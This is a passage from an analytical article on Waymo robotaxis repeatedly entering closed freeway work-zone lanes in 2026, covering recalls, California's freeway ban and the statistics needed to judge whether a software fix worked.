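| More help from remote staff after a car enters a zone | Time until the car leaves or stops safely |

Neither filing includes any of these measurements. Counting only the cars that enter closed lanes would also understate the benefit, because lower speeds and faster assistance make an entry less dangerous without preventing it.

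NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the letter acknowledging the recall, requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. Waymo reached 100% on 29 June, within two weeks of the first update, so the recall succeeded by that measure, but the measure doesn't show whether the software worked.

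### Two dates for the return to freeways

Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, four days before the last cars had the new software. Public freeway rides returned about a month later, as Holt (2026) reported on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. They resumed in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

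The filing doesn't specify how many cars used freeways from 25 June or whether they carried passengers. A count of incident-free days from that date includes 34 days before public rides reportedly returned on 29 July, when there may have been little freeway driving. Waymo then brought the rides back only gradually, according to Clubic's French report on the recalls, *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*

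### The autumn entries and California's order

Waymo's cars were involved in eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to Rivers. Three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates the incident to 5 November. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* gives the same date but mentions only one car. Three is better supported, because CBS News attributes that figure to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates driverless cars there.

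On 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break, a manoeuvre to slow traffic. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

Waymo made another change the same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Wilkins calls it a software update, while Clubic describes it as a change to where the cars could drive, which fits the stated purpose better. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

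On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on California freeways. It announced the order on 17 November and said it would lift the restriction only when Waymo had shown that its corrections worked. The evidence has to cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

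On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086 over the closed lanes, along with the police hand-signal recall described earlier. Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 cars with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. When Rivers wrote about it on 30 November, Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

### Why cars entered closed lanes again

The best-supported explanation is that the June software didn't fully fix the original problem. On 9 November, the cars entered lanes closed with cones, as the Bay Area cars had in May. Wilkins quotes the official description of the autumn fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which resembles the two causes from June. The June software may still have made the problem less common.

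Phil Koopman, a self-driving car specialist at Carnegie Mellon, suggested a possible reason in an interview with The Verge. According to Clubic's account of the interview, he thinks Waymo's cars have struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company moved to end-to-end learning.

Koopman's explanation is plausible but hard to confirm without the cars' records. Waymo's onboard check of each proposed path could reject a path between cones only if the software recognised that the lane was closed, so the fault may involve more than the learned planner.

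New kinds of closure can partly explain the recurrence. A traffic break has no cones, and the closure moves along the freeway with the police vehicles. The June remedy improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so it may not have applied on Interstate 280. The November recall also covers sixth-generation systems, which the June recall left out. These differences do not explain why cars again drove into lanes marked with cones.

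Waymo was also expanding. CBS News reports that it added freeway rides in Austin in September, and Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the company enlarged its California service area in August. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links this growth to cars meeting situations they have no script for. More driving would produce more entries even if the software had improved.

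Comparing the two periods gives a rough check on the June software. Thirteen cars entered closures in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, or 0.34 a day. Eleven did so in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or 0.275 a day, which is only about 20% lower. If the software had made a car ten times less likely to enter each closure, Waymo's cars would have had to pass about eight times as many closures per day in the autumn to produce that rate.

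The number of recalled cars rose by only 16%, from 3,871 to 4,488. These totals aren't fully comparable, since the June recall left out cars that couldn't use freeways without a driver. Freeway driving could have grown much faster than the fleet, but the recall figures are no evidence that it grew eightfold.

Better reporting could make the autumn look worse than it was. The June software was meant to detect when a car might already be in a construction zone, which could also help Waymo find entries it would previously have missed. If Waymo had noticed only half of the entries in spring and all of them in autumn, the real rate would have fallen by about 60%, from 0.68 a day to 0.275. Still, better reporting can't explain why cars with the updated software entered construction zones at all.

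The comparison also depends on when each period starts. Public freeway rides began in November 2025. If the 13 listed cars were the only ones up to 18 May, the average over those six months was about 0.07 a day. The higher figure comes from starting the count on the day of the first listed incident.

August and September could provide better evidence. At the autumn rate, the 64 days from 29 July to 30 September would have produced about 18 entries. The press accounts begin their count on 1 October and don't establish whether there were any entries in those 64 days. If there were none, chance alone is very unlikely to explain it. Waymo might have driven far less on freeways in those months, changed its software again around October, or met more closures in the autumn. If there were some, the count of 11 understates the problem after the fix.

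### How long a fix has to hold

A period without incidents is weak evidence if incidents are already rare. Suppose that entries happen independently at an average rate of λ per day, and that the amount and type of driving stay the same. The probability of no entries in T days is

P(no entries) = e^(−λT).

The autumn rate was 11/40 = 0.275 per day, so a tenfold reduction would bring λ down to 0.0275. To be 95% confident that the rate is now below that level, Waymo would need a period so long that a fleet with a rate of 0.0275 would have only a 5% chance of getting through it without an entry:

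T = −ln(0.05) / 0.0275 ≈ 109 days.

One entry during those 109 days would extend the test to about 173 days. The test is also hard for a good fix to pass. Software that cut the rate exactly tenfold would have only a 5% chance of completing 109 days without an entry, and software that cut it a hundredfold would have a 74% chance.

The starting rate is also uncertain, because eleven independent events in 40 days are compatible with a true rate of about 0.14 to 0.49 a day. Showing a tenfold reduction would take 218 days at the lower rate and 61 days at the higher one.

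Three days after Waymo's change of 6 November, three more cars entered closed lanes. The change therefore didn't eliminate the problem, but three days is too short to tell whether it made such entries less common.

The days since Waymo stopped freeway rides don't count towards the 109, because cars that aren't on freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes. California wants evidence before it allows driverless cars back on its freeways, but Waymo can't collect evidence from driverless trips there until the cars return.

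Tests with staff behind the wheel can supply some of the evidence. If the test fleet met closures a tenth as often as the public service did, it would need about three years of ordinary driving to meet as many as the service met in 109 days. Waymo could shorten that by deliberately sending test cars past closures.

NHTSA faces a similar problem with Waymo's earlier school-bus recall. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the recall's software update had failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it, according to The Straits Times. That is a good reason to investigate, but the updated cars had been driving for about a year. If the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it, most violations can come after the fix even if their rate has dropped.

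### Several cars at one closure

The calculation above treats every car as an independent event, which is probably wrong. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes at the same site, as with the false map alarms described earlier. AI Incident Database (2026) groups all 13 cars from the spring into a single incident, although they entered closures on three dates and in two regions.

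Statisticians can adjust for this by estimating how many independent observations a group is worth. If m cars pass the same closure and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the group is worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent cars. A ρ of 0 means that one car's result tells nothing about the next, and a ρ of 1 means that they all do the same. If the seven Bay Area cars met one closure and ρ was 0.5, they would count as 1.75 independent cars. If ρ was 0.9, they would count as 1.1. The filing doesn't specify whether they all entered at the same place.

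Successes need the same adjustment. If 100 cars pass one well-marked closure safely and ρ is 0.5, those 100 passes count as about two independent successes. If most passes were at a few long-running sites, Waymo could report thousands of safe passes and still have little evidence about unusual closures.

This estimate for the autumn assumes that the three Burlingame cars are among the eight entries up to 6 November and that they entered at one site, as the three cars of 9 November did at another. The other five cars could then have entered at up to five more sites, for a total of at most seven sites, or 0.175 a day. The table shows how long Waymo would need to go without an incident, at equal exposure, to demonstrate different levels of improvement.

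| Improvement to demonstrate, with 95% confidence | Days if each car is independent | Days if each of seven sites is one event |
|---|---|---|
| Any reduction | 11 | 17 |
| Half the autumn rate | 22 | 34 |
| A tenth of the autumn rate | 109 | 171 |
| A hundredth of the autumn rate | 1,089 | 1,712 |

Counting each site once makes the statistics more realistic but discards information about harm, since seven cars in a construction zone are more dangerous than one. A regulator would need both counts. The number of sites helps show how common the failure is, and the number of cars shows how many people it exposed to danger and how quickly Waymo warned the rest of its fleet after the first entry.

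### Counting closures instead of days

Days are a poor measure of exposure because the number of closures a fleet meets can change from week to week. The entry rate depends on two things:

entries per day = closures passed per day × probability of entry at each closure.

Routing cars around planned roadworks reduces the number of closures they encounter, while better recognition makes them less likely to enter the ones they do encounter. A company that reports only entries per day can't show which of these changed. The difference matters when a closure is missing from the official data or the crew starts early, because the car then has to recognize the closure itself.

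In a made-up example, Waymo's cars pass 2,000 closures in spring and enter 13 of them, or 0.65%. In autumn they pass 8,000 and enter 11, or 0.14%. The software has become almost five times better at staying out of closures, although the number of entries has barely changed. If the cars had passed 1,000 closures in autumn and still entered 11, the rate would have risen to 1.1%, and the software would have become worse.

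Miles driven beside closed lanes would be an even better measure than the number of closures. A car can enter a closure at any gap between cones, and at FHWA's maximum spacing of 130 ft, a mile of closed lane has about 40 gaps. In a count of closures, a quarter-mile patching job counts as much as a five-mile repaving project, even though the longer one has 20 times as many gaps where a car could enter, as the Bay Area cars did in May.

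The measure would still have to separate closures by type, because driving a mile beside a concrete barrier tests the system very little. For each type, a useful report would list the miles of closure passed, the number of different sites, the number of times a vehicle entered the closure, and the software version. It would also include entries that a safety driver or remote staff prevented. Total freeway miles can't replace these figures, because thousands of miles on open freeways may not show how a fleet behaves at cones.

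### Waymo's case and the regulator's

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the autumn closed-lane incidents. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and The Straits Times reports its claim that the technology greatly reduces crashes that cause injuries. If these claims are accurate, taking the cars off freeways could reduce safety, because some passengers might make the same trips with human drivers.

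None of the 11 entries led to a collision, which is reassuring but statistically weak evidence. Even if the entries were independent, the result would be compatible with a collision in up to about 24% of entries, or about 35% if only seven sites were independent. The true risk may be far lower, but 11 entries are too few to show that.

The overall record doesn't settle the question either, because work zones make up a small share of driving. Suppose that humans crash equally often everywhere, that 1% of a robotaxi's miles are in work zones, and that it has 5% of the human crash rate on other roads but twice the human rate in work zones. Its overall rate would be

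0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 2 ≈ 0.07

of the human rate. The company could truthfully report 93% fewer crashes while its cars were twice as dangerous as human drivers near construction workers.

The DMV based its order on the danger to people at the sites, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered active zones containing workers, vehicles and equipment. It also noted that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had corrected its software. Waymo had acknowledged the same kind of danger in June, when it told NHTSA that driving at speed in a freeway construction zone increases the potential for collisions.

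A regulator can act on that danger before a collision happens. In May, the cars drove into lanes where people were working and expected no traffic, and workers on foot have almost no protection from a car at freeway speed. A temporary ban on freeway driving also leaves most of the service running. Waymo said it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets. The order therefore seems proportionate, even though it doesn't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

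### Why the human comparison doesn't work yet

Roughly 900 people a year died in US work-zone crashes in the early 2020s, according to federal crash data. Nearly all of these crashes involved human drivers, and most of the people killed were drivers or passengers, not workers. The total covers crashes in and around work zones, including many in which nobody drove into a closed lane.

Waymo has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison between those 900 deaths and its record of no reported collisions in the autumn entries. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so 900 deaths amount to about one for every 3.7 billion miles of all driving. At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of about 0.05 work-zone deaths over 200 million miles, roughly the driverless distance Waymo had announced earlier in 2026. Zero deaths is therefore the likely result for Waymo whether its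 cars are better than human drivers, equally good or several times worse. The cars would have to drive about 11 billion miles without a work-zone death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was below the human one, even if they drove on the same mix of roads.

Comparing entries would require much less driving, but there is no good count of entries by human drivers. A driver who passes between two cones, notices the mistake and returns to the open lane usually leaves no official record, but Waymo can find such entries in its cars' data. Comparing Waymo's entries with police reports on human drivers would therefore make the humans look better than they are. A comparison based only on deaths can't detect the robotaxis' mistakes.

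Comparing robotaxis and human drivers at the same closures would be fairer. Suppose that 1% of the vehicles passing the Bay Area site on 18 May were Waymo's, as on the sample freeway, and that all seven cars that entered did so at one closure. Human drivers would have had to enter it about 700 times to match the robotaxis' rate. It seems unlikely that so many drivers would enter an active site without anyone reporting it, so the robotaxis probably did much worse than people there. But this site drew attention because the robotaxis failed there, so it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers at an average closure.

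Researchers could fill in the missing data on human drivers by placing cameras at a random sample of closures and counting the vehicles that pass, the ones that enter a closed lane and the ones that come near a worker. Waymo would have to provide the same counts for its cars, including the closures they passed without trouble. Until someone publishes both sets of figures, neither Waymo's lower overall crash rate nor its repeated entries into closed lanes can show how dangerous a robotaxi is compared with a human driver at a freeway work zone.
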